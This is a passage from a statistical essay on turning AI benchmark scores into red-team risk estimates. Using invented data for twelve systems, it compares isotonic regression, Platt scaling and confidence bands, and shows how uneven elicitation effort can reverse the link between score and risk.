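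Oron and Flournoy (2017), in *Centered Isotonic Regression*, object to the flat stretches because dose-response researchers generally expect the response to keep rising. In their version, each block's value applies at the block's average score, and straight lines connect these points, so the spacing of the scores matters again. System 9, with a score of 63, would get about 59 percent, compared with 67 percent under ordinary isotonic regression.

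### Scores without a trial

Isotonic regression determines the curve only at scores in the data. For a new system that scores 27, between system 3 at 25 and system 4 at 31, any probability from 0 to 1/3 would keep the curve from falling, so we need a convention for choosing one. The machine-learning library scikit-learn draws a straight line between the neighbouring values, which gives 11 percent. Wüthrich and Ziegel take the average of the two values, which gives 17 percent. Rossellini and colleagues mention using the value at the nearest observed score, which gives 0 percent.

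The earlier decision rule calls for safeguards above 5 percent, so the developer would apply safeguards under the first two conventions and release the system without them under the third. Oron and Flournoy say linear interpolation is arguably the safest choice when data are few, but they call estimates between the observed points rather speculative.

A score outside the observed range has a neighbour on only one side. By default, scikit-learn returns "not a number" for such a score. Users can instead set it to raise an error or to clip, which means using the value at the nearest end of the range. A more capable successor may well score above every earlier system. If it scores 92, clipping gives it a 100 percent chance of trial success, based only on one successful trial on system 12.

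Fitted values of exactly 0 and 1 are a problem even inside the range, because a single outcome that contradicts one makes some measures of forecast error infinite. Berta and colleagues avoid this in their experiments with Laplace smoothing, which adds imaginary outcomes to each block. Adding one success and one failure to each of the five blocks here would change the fitted values to 20, 40, 50, 60 and 67 percent. The smoothed curve would still rise, but its values would no longer be the observed success rates.

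### Why the curve rises whatever the data

PAV finds the curve with the smallest squared error on the fitting data among all curves that never fall. For the twelve systems, that error is 1.83, compared with 2.92 for a flat line at the overall success rate of 5/12. Jordan, Mühlemann and Ziegel (2019), in *Optimal solutions to the isotonic regression problem*, explain that the same curve is also the best fit under every Bregman loss, a large family of error measures that includes the logarithmic loss common in machine learning.

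But none of these measures tests whether the curve should rise. The condition *m*₁ ≤ *m*₂ ≤ … ≤ *m*ₙ rules out a falling curve regardless of the data. If the outcomes in the table were reversed, so that the lowest-scoring systems succeeded most often, PAV would pool all twelve systems at 5/12, giving a flat line even though risk fell as scores rose.

Scores unrelated to the red-team task usually produce a rising curve too. Five successes can be distributed over twelve ranks in 792 ways, of which 66 give a flat line and 726 give at least one upward step. The chance of a rise in that case is therefore 92 percent. Larger samples don't solve this problem. Rossellini and colleagues cite a 1954 result that, when there is no relationship, the expected number of distinct fitted values grows with the logarithm of the sample size.

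The ranking can also seem to improve. The AUC rose from 27/35 (0.77) for the original scores to 29.5/35 (0.84) for the fitted values, because pooling turned five wrongly ordered pairs into ties, each of which counts as half a correct pair. Berta and colleagues prove that isotonic regression never lowers the AUC on the data it is fitted to. This doesn't contradict the rule that calibration can't add discriminating power, because PAV tied systems based on their outcomes, and the improvement may not carry over to new systems.

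### Where the assumption came from

Statisticians developed the method to estimate probabilities whose order they already knew. Ayer, Brunk and colleagues (1955), in *An Empirical Distribution Function for Sampling with Incomplete Information*, considered a series of events whose probabilities were unknown but could never increase from one event to the next. They showed that pooling gives the maximum likelihood estimates, the probabilities under which the observed results are most likely. Their examples were biological assays and proximity fuzes, which detonate a shell when it comes near its target.

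Several people made the discovery at about the same time. According to de Leeuw and colleagues, Constance van Eeden defended a more general treatment in Amsterdam in 1958, and her supervisor said in his speech that an American professor had published just before she finished.

The older use most like red-teaming is dose-response research, which studies how the chance of an effect changes with the dose. Oron and Flournoy note that these studies typically have few doses and few subjects, because of ethical constraints and limited time and money. But a toxicologist has a biological reason to expect a larger dose of poison to kill at least as many animals as a smaller one, while the claim that risk never falls as benchmark scores rise has no comparable support.

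Zadrozny and Elkan (2002), in *Transforming classifier scores into accurate multiclass probability estimates*, brought isotonic regression to machine learning as a way to calibrate any classifier that ranks its cases. A classifier is usually trained on examples of the outcome it predicts, which gives some reason to trust its ranking, but capability benchmarks usually measure something other than success in a given red-team trial. Even for classifiers, Naeini and Cooper (2018), in *Binary classifier calibration using an ensemble of piecewise linear regression models*, name the monotonicity assumption as the key limitation of isotonic calibration and propose a method that relaxes it.

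### S-curves and fixed bins

Platt scaling, the best-known alternative, fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters:

P(*Y* = 1 | *s*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*As* + *B*))

Here *s* is the score, *A* sets the direction and steepness of the curve, and *A* and *B* together set the score at which it crosses 50 percent. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) describes how to fit the curve by maximum likelihood. To limit overfitting, Platt's procedure replaces the outcomes 1 and 0 with less extreme targets that depend on the number of successes and failures. With five successes and seven failures, the targets are 6/7 and 1/9, and the fit gives *A* = −0.033 and *B* = 1.93.

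An even simpler method is to divide the range of scores into fixed bins and use the success rate in each. The table compares the isotonic fit with Platt scaling, four fixed bins (0–25, 26–50, 51–75 and 76–100) and five fixed bins (0–20, 21–40 and so on). All estimates are percentages.

| Score | Outcome | Isotonic | Platt | Four bins | Five bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
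| 18 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 33 |
| 31 | 1 | 33 | 29 | 33 | 33 |
| 38 | 0 | 33 | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| 44 | 0 | 33 | 38 | 33 | 33 |
| 52 | 1 | 50 | 45 | 75 | 33 |
| 57 | 0 | 50 | 49 | 75 | 33 |
| 63 | 1 | 67 | 54 | 75 | 67 |
| 70 | 1 | 67 | 59 | 75 | 67 |
| 78 | 0 | 67 | 66 | 50 | 67 |
| 85 | 1 | 100 | 71 | 50 | 100 |

Platt scaling uses all twelve trials to set two numbers, so its curve is smooth and avoids probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. The curve's direction also depends on the data, so reversed outcomes would produce a falling curve. But the method makes a strong assumption about the curve's shape. Silva Filho and colleagues derive the S-curve by assuming that positive and negative cases each have normally distributed scores, with the same variance. They show that it fits badly when a classifier is overconfident, and would then probably make calibration worse. Platt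 scaling would also fail if some defence made the chance of a successful attack level off at 60 percent, because a rising S-curve always heads towards 100 percent. An isotonic curve could follow such a plateau.

The difference matters most at low scores, where a developer hopes to find systems that need no safeguards. The isotonic fit estimates a risk of 0 percent for the three lowest-scoring systems, below the 5 percent cut-off. The S-curve would estimate 13 percent even for a system with a score of 0, so every system would need safeguards. Neither estimate is well supported, because only three trials took place at scores below 31.

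Binning assumes nothing about the curve's direction or overall shape, only that the success rate is roughly constant within each interval. Zadrozny and Elkan, in *Obtaining Calibrated Probability Estimates from Decision Trees and Naive Bayesian Classifiers*, found that binning significantly improved the probabilities of naive Bayes, a simple type of classifier, on a large data set. With twelve trials, the estimates depend too much on the choice of bin edges. At the top of the range, the estimated risk falls from 75 to 50 percent with four bins but rises to 100 percent with five. Isotonic regression removes this choice by using the outcomes to set the edges. On a large public data set, Berta and colleagues found that a binning method with no assumption about order began to overfit as the number of bins grew, while isotonic regression did not.

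Isotonic regression also has a theoretical advantage over Platt scaling. Rossellini and colleagues prove that its average calibration error on new cases from the same population shrinks to zero as the sample grows, even if the true risk doesn't rise with the score. No such guarantee is possible for Platt scaling. But their bound on the error shrinks so slowly that halving it takes roughly 64 times as many trials. With twelve trials, the bound is still above 1, the largest error possible.

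Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana calibrated boosted decision trees, which combine many simple classifiers, on eight prediction problems, using 32 to 8,192 calibration cases. With fewer than about 2,000 cases, Platt scaling, which fits an S-curve, had lower squared error on test data than isotonic regression. They attribute this to isotonic regression's greater flexibility, which lets it fit noise more easily.

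## What the fitted curve is worth with a dozen trials

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana compared isotonic regression with Platt scaling on calibration sets of 32 or more cases. With twelve trials, a single result can move a large part of the curve.

### Changing one outcome

System 12 has the highest score and succeeded in its only trial. If it had failed, PAV would have pooled it with systems 9 to 11, lowering the estimate from 100 to 50 percent at a score of 85 and from 67 to 50 percent at scores from 63 to 78. If system 4 had failed, no system below 52 would have succeeded, and the estimates from 31 to 44 would have dropped from 33 percent to 0. Under the 5 percent rule, the developer would have released six systems without safeguards instead of three.

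The table shows how far each estimate can move when exactly one of the twelve outcomes changes.

| Score | Fitted value | Lowest after one change | Highest after one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| 18 | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 25 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 31 | 33% | 0% | 60% |
| 38 | 33% | 0% | 60% |
| 44 | 33% | 0% | 67% |
| 52 | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| 57 | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| 63 | 67% | 33% | 100% |
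| 70 | 67% | 40% | 100% |
| 78 | 67% | 40% | 100% |
| 85 | 100% | 50% | 100% |

Such changes are plausible, because a system that succeeds half the time is as likely to fail its one trial as to pass it, and several of the twelve may be like that. Platt scaling also reacts to a changed outcome, but less. If system 12 had failed, the Platt estimate at a score of 85 would have dropped from 71 to 46 percent, half the drop of the isotonic fit.

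### Why the ends go to 0 and 1

The extreme values at the two ends follow from the min-max formula. A run that includes the lowest-scoring system must start there, so that system's fitted value is the smallest of the averages of *y*₁, of *y*₁ and *y*₂, and so on. The first average is *y*₁ itself, so if the system fails its trial, its fitted value is exactly 0, whatever the other eleven results are. Likewise, the highest-scoring system gets exactly 1 whenever its trial succeeds. In the middle of the range, a lucky or unlucky result can be averaged with neighbours on either side, but a failure at the bottom has no neighbour below it and so can never be in the wrong order.

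If the lowest-scoring system has a true risk of 20 percent, the curve will put its risk at 0 in four cases out of five. Adding higher-scoring systems does not make this error less likely, because the lowest system's estimate still depends on whether its one trial failed. Even a thousand systems would only shorten the range of scores affected.

*Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (2015) examines isotonic regression under logarithmic loss, which penalises a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Under realistic assumptions, a large enough test set will almost certainly contain a success with a score below every score in the calibration set. Isotonic regression will usually have given that success a probability of 0, which makes the average loss infinite, whereas the loss under Platt's method is always finite.

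### What three failures rule out

A fitted value of 0 is not very informative without a margin of error. The standard margin for a count of successes is the exact binomial limit, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The 95 percent upper limit is the highest risk that would still give at least a 5 percent chance of seeing the observed number of successes or fewer.

With no successes in *n* trials, the limit has a simple form. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting that equal to 0.05 gives

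upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The isotonic estimate for the bottom block is 0, but with no successes in three trials, the upper limit on the risk is 63 percent. Getting that limit below the developer's 5 percent cut-off would take 59 trials without a success. The evidence for the top of the curve is even weaker, because the fitted value is 100 percent but one success in one trial rules out only risks below 5 percent.

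If risk never falls as scores rise, the evaluator can use more of the data to limit system 1's risk, which is the lowest in any group that contains it. The other systems can only make successes more likely, so a low count is no more likely than if they all shared system 1's risk. An upper limit computed for the group therefore also holds for system 1. Pooling the six lowest systems gives one success in six trials and a limit of 58 percent. Doubling the number of trials lowers the limit by only five points because one of the three extra trials succeeded.

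The limit applies only to the lowest-scoring member of the group. System 3 may have a higher risk than systems 1 and 2, so their failures cannot lower its limit. To set a limit for system 3, the evaluator has to use a group that starts at system 3.

### Blocks that the outcomes have chosen

The binomial formula for such a limit assumes that the evaluator chose the group before seeing the outcomes. Each block of the isotonic fit has the numbers of trials and successes that the formula needs, but it violates this assumption because PAV draws the block boundaries after the outcomes are known.

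Searching the results for a group can easily produce a misleading one. Suppose all twelve systems have a true risk of 50 percent. The chance that five systems named in advance all fail is 1/32, or about 3 percent. If they do, the formula gives an upper limit of 45 percent, which is too low, but an error rate of 3 percent is within the promised 5. The chance that five neighbouring systems somewhere among the twelve all fail is 14 percent, so an evaluator who looks for the longest run of failures and applies the formula to it will be wrong far more often than promised.

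Any PAV block with a value between 0 and 1 starts with a success and ends with a failure, since PAV would not have merged its members otherwise. A block of two with a value of 1/2, like systems 7 and 8, is therefore always one success followed by one failure. The formula treats the number of successes in such a block as random, but it can only be one.

The run of failures at the bottom is an exception. Its limit can fall below system 1's true risk only if the run is so long that it had less than a 5 percent chance of occurring, so the 63 percent limit is valid under monotonicity. It is no longer valid if the evaluator also computes the 58 percent limit for six systems and reports the lower of the two, because either limit could then be too low.

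Resampling does not give a reliable margin of error either. The bootstrap, a common method for estimating margins of error, draws many new samples from the observed cases, refits the curve to each and measures the spread of the results. For the twelve systems, 97 percent of such samples contain at least one of systems 1 to 3, and all of those give an estimate of exactly 0 at a score of 10. The bootstrap's 95 percent upper limit would therefore be 0 percent, whereas the exact method gives 63 percent. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022) report in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* that theoretical work has found resampling schemes inconsistent for isotonic regression, meaning they can stay wrong however large the sample.

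### Two theorems about binary outcomes

The July 2026 paper by Rossellini and colleagues contains the most general results on what isotonic regression can do with yes-or-no outcomes. The first concerns the number of distinct values in the fit. For *n* trials, the largest possible number is

3/(4π²)^(1/3) × *n*^(2/3) + a smaller correction

where the constant is about 0.88. For twelve trials the leading term is 4.6, close to the exact maximum of five. For 1,000 trials the exact maximum is 89. An earlier bound by Dimitriadis and colleagues, 3*n*^(2/3), gives nearly 16 for twelve trials, more than there are trials.

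The theorem limits how finely the curve can divide the range of scores. With 1,000 trials, the average block must contain at least eleven trials. With twelve, the average can be as low as 2.4, so the fit can have many steps with very little data behind each. Reaching the maximum number of steps doesn't indicate a strong relationship between score and risk. Rossellini and colleagues think that for ordinary independent data the number of steps grows only about as fast as the cube root of the sample size, so a fit with as many steps as the data allow is unusual.

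Their second theorem uses this count to bound the calibration error on new cases, meaning the average gap between the fitted probability and the true success rate among cases that receive it. The argument runs as follows. Each block's value is an average, and an average over many trials is probably close to the true rate. There are only so many ways of cutting a line of *n* scores into intervals, so this closeness can hold for all possible intervals at once, including those that PAV chooses after seeing the outcomes. Since the number of blocks is limited, the errors of the separate blocks cannot add up to too much. The resulting bound is proportional to

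*n*^(−1/6) × √(log *n*)

Monotonicity plays no part in the proof, which concerns only the average rate within each block.

The bound is above 1 for twelve trials, and even 1,000 trials would not make it useful. If the constant in front were one, the bound would still be 0.83 at 1,000 trials and would not drop below 0.5 until about 97,000. An evaluator could guarantee an error of at most 0.5 by ignoring the data and giving every system a probability of 50 percent. The constants in the proof are much larger than one, and at 95 percent confidence they give a bound of about 19 for twelve trials and 9 for 1,000.

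Rossellini and colleagues believe that the bound is loose. They cite a faster rate, *n*^(−1/3), for a class of true curves that includes every rising one. With a constant of one, the average error would be 44 percentage points for twelve trials and 10 points for 1,000. The true constant could be smaller, but the theory does not guarantee useful accuracy from a dozen trials.

### Limits that use the order

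Statisticians in dose-response research have had to work with samples of this size for decades, and they have methods that give valid limits. Morris described one in 1988, and Oron and Flournoy set it out step by step. The calculation of upper limits starts at the highest dose, or here the highest score, and works downwards. For system *j* and a candidate risk *θ*, define

*G*ⱼ(*θ*) = P(fewer successes than observed) + P(exactly the observed number) × *G*ⱼ₊₁(*θ*)

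where both probabilities refer to the trials on system *j* alone. The upper limit for system *j* is the *θ* at which *G*ⱼ(*θ*) equals 0.05. At the highest score there is no *G*ⱼ₊₁, and the method uses the ordinary Clopper-Pearson limit.

With one trial per system, the recursion is short enough to do by hand. System 12 succeeded, so its limit is 100 percent and *G*₁₂ is 1. For each system below it, a failure multiplies the previous *G* by 1 − *θ*, and a success replaces it with (1 − *θ*) + *θG*. The limits for the three lowest systems are 54, 65 and 78 percent. System 1's limit is below both 63 and 58 percent, and it is valid because the procedure treats each system separately and no outcome has influenced the grouping. But for system 3, whose fitted risk is also 0, the method cannot exclude a risk of 75 percent.

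Anyone who implements the method should use the version in Oron and Flournoy. They found an apparent misprint in the published formula that makes the recursion impossible to carry out, and Morris confirmed the correction. They also replace Morris's limits with limits from Wilson's binomial formula wherever Wilson's are tighter.

### Centred isotonic regression in simulations

Oron and Flournoy's version of the curve, centred isotonic regression, replaces the flat stretches with sloping lines between block centres. This should improve on ordinary pooling, which is biased. If risk truly rises from one dose to the next but the results come out in the wrong order, chance has pushed at least one of them in the wrong direction. Pooling removes part of this error by making the two estimates equal, but the true difference is still greater than zero. Putting the pooled value at a single point between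 the doses removes more of the error.

Simulations compared centred and ordinary isotonic regression on thousands of randomly drawn curves, with five doses and a total of 20, 40 or 80 trials. With 20 trials, the two methods gave different estimates in about half of the runs. Where they differed, centring roughly halved the mean squared error for the two smooth families of curves. At the middle dose, with 20 trials and logistic curves, the typical error was 11 percentage points with centring and 17 without.

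For a third family of curves, shaped like staircases, centring made the estimates worse, and with 80 trials it more than doubled the squared error. Oron and Flournoy call such curves pathological and rare in dose-response work, but the curves may be less rare for AI risk. If an attack needs several skills, as in Irregular's threat models, the chance of success may stay near zero until a system has all of them, then jump. Before preferring the centred curve, an evaluator would need a reason beyond the twelve trials to expect a gradual rise.

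Centring also leaves the two ends of the curve unchanged. The estimate for system 1 is 0 with either method.

The simulations show roughly how precise a good method can be. For logistic curves with 20 trials, the 90 percent intervals were 47 percentage points wide on average. With 80 trials, 16 at each dose, the average width fell to 28 points. The intervals were somewhat conservative, since they contained the true value at least 95 percent of the time.

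These figures apply to studies in which the researchers fixed the number of trials at each dose beforehand. In many studies, each result determines the next dose, just as a red team might turn to a weaker system after breaking a stronger one. Oron and Flournoy simulated such a design to estimate the dose at which the risk reaches 30 percent, which corresponds to a threshold capability score. With 20 trials and smooth curves, the nominal 90 percent intervals contained the true dose only 80 percent of the time.

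### A band for the whole curve

Morris's limits hold for one score at a time. A developer who wants to look up any score on the curve needs a band that contains the whole true curve with 95 percent probability. Dimitriadis and colleagues construct a band that accounts for the data choosing the groups. They compute exact binomial limits for every run of consecutive systems, ordered by score, and set the limits wide enough that all of them hold at once.

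Twelve systems have 78 such runs, each with an upper and a lower limit, for a total of 156 limits. To keep the total chance of an error at 5 percent, each limit may have a 0.05/156 chance of being wrong, or about 0.03 percent. The upper edge of the band at a given score is the lowest upper limit from any run that starts at or above that score. The lower edge is the highest lower limit from any run that ends at or below it. Because the 5 percent already accounts for every run, the evaluator can use whichever run gives the tightest limit.

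For the invented data, the band's upper edge at the lowest score is 84 percent, based on two successes among systems 1 to 8. Its lower edge at the highest score is 8 percent, based on five successes among systems 4 to 12. A flat line at any height between 8 and 84 percent therefore fits inside the band. With this method, the twelve trials cannot establish that risk rises with the score, or how steeply.

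The band is conservative, in that it contained the true curve more than 99.8 percent of the time in simulations with 512 or more observations, well above the nominal 95 percent. Dimitriadis and colleagues do not recommend it for small samples and say that a reasonably narrow band takes at least 5,000 observations. They applied it to a million births and concluded with 95 percent confidence that when a model predicts a 5 percent chance of low birth weight, the true chance is between 4.6 and 6.7 percent. Even with that many cases, the range is about two percentage points wide at 5 percent, which is also the developer's cut-off.

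Morris's limits, the intervals for the centred curve and this band are all valid only if risk never falls as the score rises. Dimitriadis and colleagues can use their band to test that assumption, because the band's edges cross if the data contradict the assumption strongly enough. But the test also needs a lot of data. One of their simulated curves climbs to 64 percent, falls to 36 percent and then climbs again. The test detected the fall in 1 percent of samples with 512 observations and in 81 percent of samples with 2,048.

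An older band by Yang and Barber remains valid even if the true curve does not always rise, in the sense that it then covers the rising curve closest to the true one. However, this band is wider. For the twelve systems, its upper edge at the lowest score is 96 percent, and its lower edge is 0 everywhere.

### Two probabilities instead of one

*Venn-Abers Predictors* (Vovk and Petej, 2014) describes a different approach to small samples. The method fits the isotonic curve twice for each new system, once as if its trial had failed and once as if it had succeeded, and reports both fitted values.

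A new system with a score of 60 would fall between system 8 at 57 and system 9 at 63. If its trial fails, PAV pools it with systems 7 and 8 and gives it a fitted value of 1/3. If its trial succeeds, PAV pools it with systems 9, 10 and 11, and the fitted value is 3/4. The Venn-Abers prediction is the pair 1/3 and 3/4. Vovk and Petej consider such a prediction useful only when the two numbers are close. Here they are 42 percentage points apart, so the estimate at 60 depends heavily on the outcome of a trial that has not taken place.

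The method has an exact guarantee for samples of any size. If the twelve old systems and the new one are independent draws from the same population, one of the two numbers is perfectly calibrated, meaning that the trial succeeds in a share *p* of the cases where that number equals *p*. This holds even if risk does not rise with score. The proof uses the fact that an isotonic fit is always perfectly calibrated on its own data. One of the two numbers comes from fitting all thirteen systems with the new system's true outcome included. Since the new system is equally likely to be any one of the thirteen, its value in that fit is calibrated too.

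But the calibrated number is 1/3 if the trial fails and 3/4 if it succeeds, and the developer has to decide before knowing the outcome. The theorem therefore does not supply a probability that anyone could use in advance. The choice matters a great deal here because the two numbers are 42 points apart. If they were close, either one should be roughly calibrated.

The guarantee concerns the success rate across many systems, not the risk of any particular one, so the range from 1/3 to 3/4 is not a confidence interval for the new system's risk. Vovk and Petej mention a simpler predictor that has the same guarantee but ignores the scores. With five successes in twelve trials, it would give 5/13 and 6/13, or 38 and 46 percent, for every new system. If half of all systems always succeeded at the task and the other half never did, each system's true risk would be either 0 or 100 percent. The guarantee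 would still hold, even though the interval would not contain any system's true risk.

The same difference appears at the low end of the score range. A new system with a score of 5 would get the Venn-Abers pair 0 and 1/4, but Morris's method could not exclude a risk of 50 percent for system 1, which scored 10. A developer who read the pair as a limit on risk would be far too confident.

Van der Laan and Alaa (2025), in *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction*, also point out that the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the evaluator might have drawn, so it does not ensure good calibration when every decision relies on the same set. An AI developer would probably reuse the same twelve trials for every new model, so an unlucky set would distort the risk prediction for each one.

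The width of the pair is still informative. Van der Laan and Alaa say that the pair is wider in small samples, where isotonic regression tends to overfit, and narrows towards a single value as data accumulate. A developer could report the width next to the fitted curve to show how much one more trial would change the estimate.

### How many cases isotonic regression needs

Experiments with classifiers give a rough idea of how much data isotonic regression needs to match or beat Platt scaling. *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) is the classic comparison of the two methods, covering nine classifiers. Platt scaling had lower squared error for all nine when the calibration set had fewer than roughly 200 to 1,000 cases, depending on the classifier. With 1,000 or more cases, isotonic regression was always as good or better.

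On small samples, Platt scaling did better than isotonic regression even where its S-curve was the wrong shape. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana conclude that an S-curve is not the right correction for the naive Bayes classifier, which pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1. Platt scaling still did better there with few cases because it has only two parameters, while the more flexible isotonic curve followed the noise. For neural networks and other classifiers whose probabilities were already good, both methods made the results worse when the calibration set was small. A benchmark score is not a probability, so it can't be used uncalibrated in the same way, but an evaluator could use the overall success rate, 42 percent in the invented data, as a baseline that a fitted curve has to beat.

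A recent comparison is less favourable to both methods. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, applied five calibration methods to 21 classifiers, including recent neural networks. They measured the average change in two kinds of forecast error, where a negative number is an improvement:

| Method | Change in logarithmic loss | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Venn-Abers | −14.2% | −4.1% |
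| Beta calibration | −13.7% | −3.9% |
| Platt scaling | −9.8% | improved |
| Isotonic regression | slightly worse | −3.7% |

Beta calibration fits a more flexible parametric curve than Platt scaling does. Isotonic regression came close to the two best methods on the Brier score but made the logarithmic loss worse on average. Estimates of exactly 0 and 1 would explain this, since the penalty for a confident mistake is at most 1 under the Brier score but has no upper limit under the logarithmic loss. Venn-Abers uses the same isotonic fits but had fewer extreme failures. Platt scaling improved the logarithmic loss in only half of the cases, and strong modern classifiers often did better without calibration.

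Part of the damage may come from the design of the experiment. Each classifier was trained on less data because some was set aside for calibration, and Manokhin and Grønhaug note that they cannot separate the effect of this loss from that of the calibration method. A developer who calibrates a benchmark score would not have this problem, because they don't need to train a classifier on the red-team trials.

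All these experiments drew their calibration and test cases from the same data set, which is easier than predicting the risk of a new AI model. They also averaged the error over all cases, whereas the decision to release a system without safeguards depends on the low end of the curve. With twelve trials, their results support using Platt scaling, or another method with few parameters, rather than isotonic regression. But such a curve is stable because its shape is assumed, and a margin of error based on the wrong shape can be badly misleading. When Dimitriadis and colleagues tested an existing confidence band that assumes a parametric form, it rarely reached its stated coverage unless the true curve was a straight diagonal or S-shaped. A developer who relies on an S-curve therefore needs evidence for that shape from outside the twelve trials.

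## When risk rises with the score, and how uneven elicitation effort breaks the link

Twelve trials are too few to test the assumption that risk never falls as the score rises, so any reason to believe or doubt it has to come from how evaluators obtain the scores.

### A claim about a population

Write *r*(*s*) for the risk at score *s*, meaning the probability of the outcome for a randomly chosen system with that score:

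*r*(*s*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*)

Monotonicity is the assumption that *r*(*s*) ≤ *r*(*t*) whenever *s* < *t*. It concerns the average risk at each score, so one system that scores 40 can still be more dangerous than another that scores 60.

These averages depend on which systems are in the population and on how evaluators tested them. Suppose two laboratories test the same systems, but one gives every system the same token budget and the other gives some systems far more than others. A system can then score differently in the two laboratories, and risk may rise with the score in one and fall in the other. A claim that risk rises with the score is therefore incomplete without the systems and test protocols it applies to.

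If risk does not always rise with the score, more data will not fix the curve. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that the isotonic fit approaches the truth as the sample grows, in the sense that the running total of successes it implies converges to the true total, but the proof assumes that risk rises with the score. Where the true risk falls, PAV pools that stretch of scores and assigns the average risk to every score in it, however many trials there are. The average is right for the stretch as a whole, which is why Rossellini and colleagues could prove that the calibration error shrinks even without monotonicity, but the average can still be wrong at every score within the stretch.

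### The likelihood ratio condition

A standard condition for monotonicity looks separately at the systems that succeeded and those that failed. Let *f*₁(*s*) be the frequency of score *s* among systems with outcome 1, and *f*₀(*s*) its frequency among systems with outcome 0. The scores have a *monotone likelihood ratio* if *f*₁(*s*)/*f*₀(*s*) never falls as *s* rises. Bayes' rule connects this ratio to the risk:

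P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*) / P(*Y* = 0 | *S* = *s*) = [P(*Y* = 1) / P(*Y* = 0)] × [*f*₁(*s*) / *f*₀(*s*)]

The left side is the odds of the outcome at score *s*. The first factor on the right is the odds in the whole population, which do not depend on *s*. If the likelihood ratio never falls as *s* rises, neither do the odds. Probability increases with the odds, so the condition is sufficient for monotonicity.

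For a yes-or-no outcome the argument also works in reverse, as *Ordinal Risk-Group Classification* (2010) shows for the strict version of the condition. Assuming a monotone likelihood ratio is therefore equivalent to assuming monotonicity. The ratio is still useful because it does not depend on the overall rate of the outcome. If the next generation of AI systems contains twice as many dangerous ones, but scores within the dangerous and harmless groups are distributed as before, the curve's height will change but it will still rise. Milgrom (1981) proved a general version for economics in *Good News and Bad News*, in which a higher signal is better news about a hidden quantity whatever one believed about it beforehand.

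In the invented data, the four score bands used earlier have likelihood ratios of 0, 0.7, 4.2 and 1.4. The third band contains 3/5 of the successes and 1/7 of the failures, and dividing the first fraction by the second gives 4.2. Multiplying each ratio by the overall odds of 5/7 gives odds of 0, 1/2, 3 and 1, or risks of 0, 33, 75 and 50 percent. The top band contains only two systems, so its drop in risk is hardly evidence against the condition.

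Risk can fall as the score rises even if dangerous systems score higher on average. Suppose successful systems have normally distributed scores with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, while unsuccessful ones have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20, and the two groups are equally large. The risk then climbs to 80 percent at a score of about 67 and falls to 6 percent at 100, because the highest scores come mostly from the unsuccessful group, whose scores are more spread out. This could happen if some harmless systems had been trained on the benchmark's answers.

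### Why risk should rise when effort is equal

Psychometrics, the study of mental tests, offers a good theoretical case for monotonicity when every system takes the same test under the same conditions. *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment* describes a theorem that Grayson proved in 1988 about tests whose questions are marked right or wrong. The usual assumptions are that a single ability lies behind all the answers, that more of this ability never makes a correct answer less likely, and that the answers are otherwise independent. The number of correct answers then has a monotone likelihood ratio in the ability, which means that a score of 40 becomes more likely relative to a score of 30 as ability increases.

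Milgrom's result implies that, in any population, systems with higher scores tend to have more of the ability. If more able systems also succeed at least as often in the red-team trial, and the score is related to the trial's outcome only through ability, then risk cannot fall as the score rises.

The weakest of these assumptions is that there is only one ability, since an attack can require several separate skills, as in Irregular's threat models. *Inferences of associated latent variables by the observable test scores* (Ligtvoet, 2025) extends a weaker form of the ordering to tests that draw on several abilities, if they are positively associated. Positive association seems plausible across successive generations of AI models, which tend to improve at many things together, but less so for a model that a developer has trained specially for one kind of task.

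Grayson's theorem also takes the test conditions as given. A system usually solves more tasks when it has more tokens, better tools or more attempts, so elicitation effort raises the score without changing the underlying system. If two systems have the same score but one needed more effort to reach it, that one is probably less capable.

The invented data show this pattern. Six systems scored between 31 and 63. The three with a low token budget all succeeded in their trials, and the three with a high budget all failed. If the budget were irrelevant, three successes among six systems would all be in the low-budget group one time in twenty.

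### The slope of the pooled curve

Suppose evaluators use only two levels of effort. Let *a*(*s*) be the risk of a system that reached score *s* with low effort, *b*(*s*) the risk of one that reached it with high effort, and *h*(*s*) the share of systems at that score that evaluators tested with high effort. A curve fitted without regard to effort estimates the average

*r*(*s*) = [1 − *h*(*s*)] × *a*(*s*) + *h*(*s*) × *b*(*s*)

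By the product rule, its slope is

*r*′(*s*) = [1 − *h*(*s*)] × *a*′(*s*) + *h*(*s*) × *b*′(*s*) − *h*′(*s*) × [*a*(*s*) − *b*(*s*)]

The first two terms average the slopes at fixed effort, which are positive if risk rises with the score at each level of effort. The last term measures the effect of the changing mix of effort. Since *a*(*s*) is normally greater than *b*(*s*), this term lowers the slope wherever the share of high-effort tests grows with the score. If it lowers the slope enough, the pooled risk falls as the score rises, even though the risk at each level of effort increases. This is a case of Simpson's paradox.

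Real elicitation effort has more than two levels. In *Efron's monotonicity property for measures on ℝ²*, Saumard and Wellner (2017) derive a formula for the sum of two continuous quantities, which here would be capability and the points that effort adds. The slope is again the average slope at fixed effort minus a correction, which is now a covariance between the risk and a quantity that describes how the mix shifts as the score rises.

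The share of high-effort tests will tend to grow with the score because effort raises scores. Evaluators may strengthen this tendency by putting more effort into testing new models that they expect to be dangerous. Often nobody can check, because the level of effort is not on record. *Frontier Lag* looked at papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, and found that only 21.2 percent of full-text papers and 2.2 percent of abstracts disclosed whether reasoning mode was on or off.

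### A worked reversal

In the following invented example, risk rises with the score at both levels of elicitation effort, but evaluators used high effort on only 10 percent of the systems that scored 20 and on 90 percent of those that scored 40.

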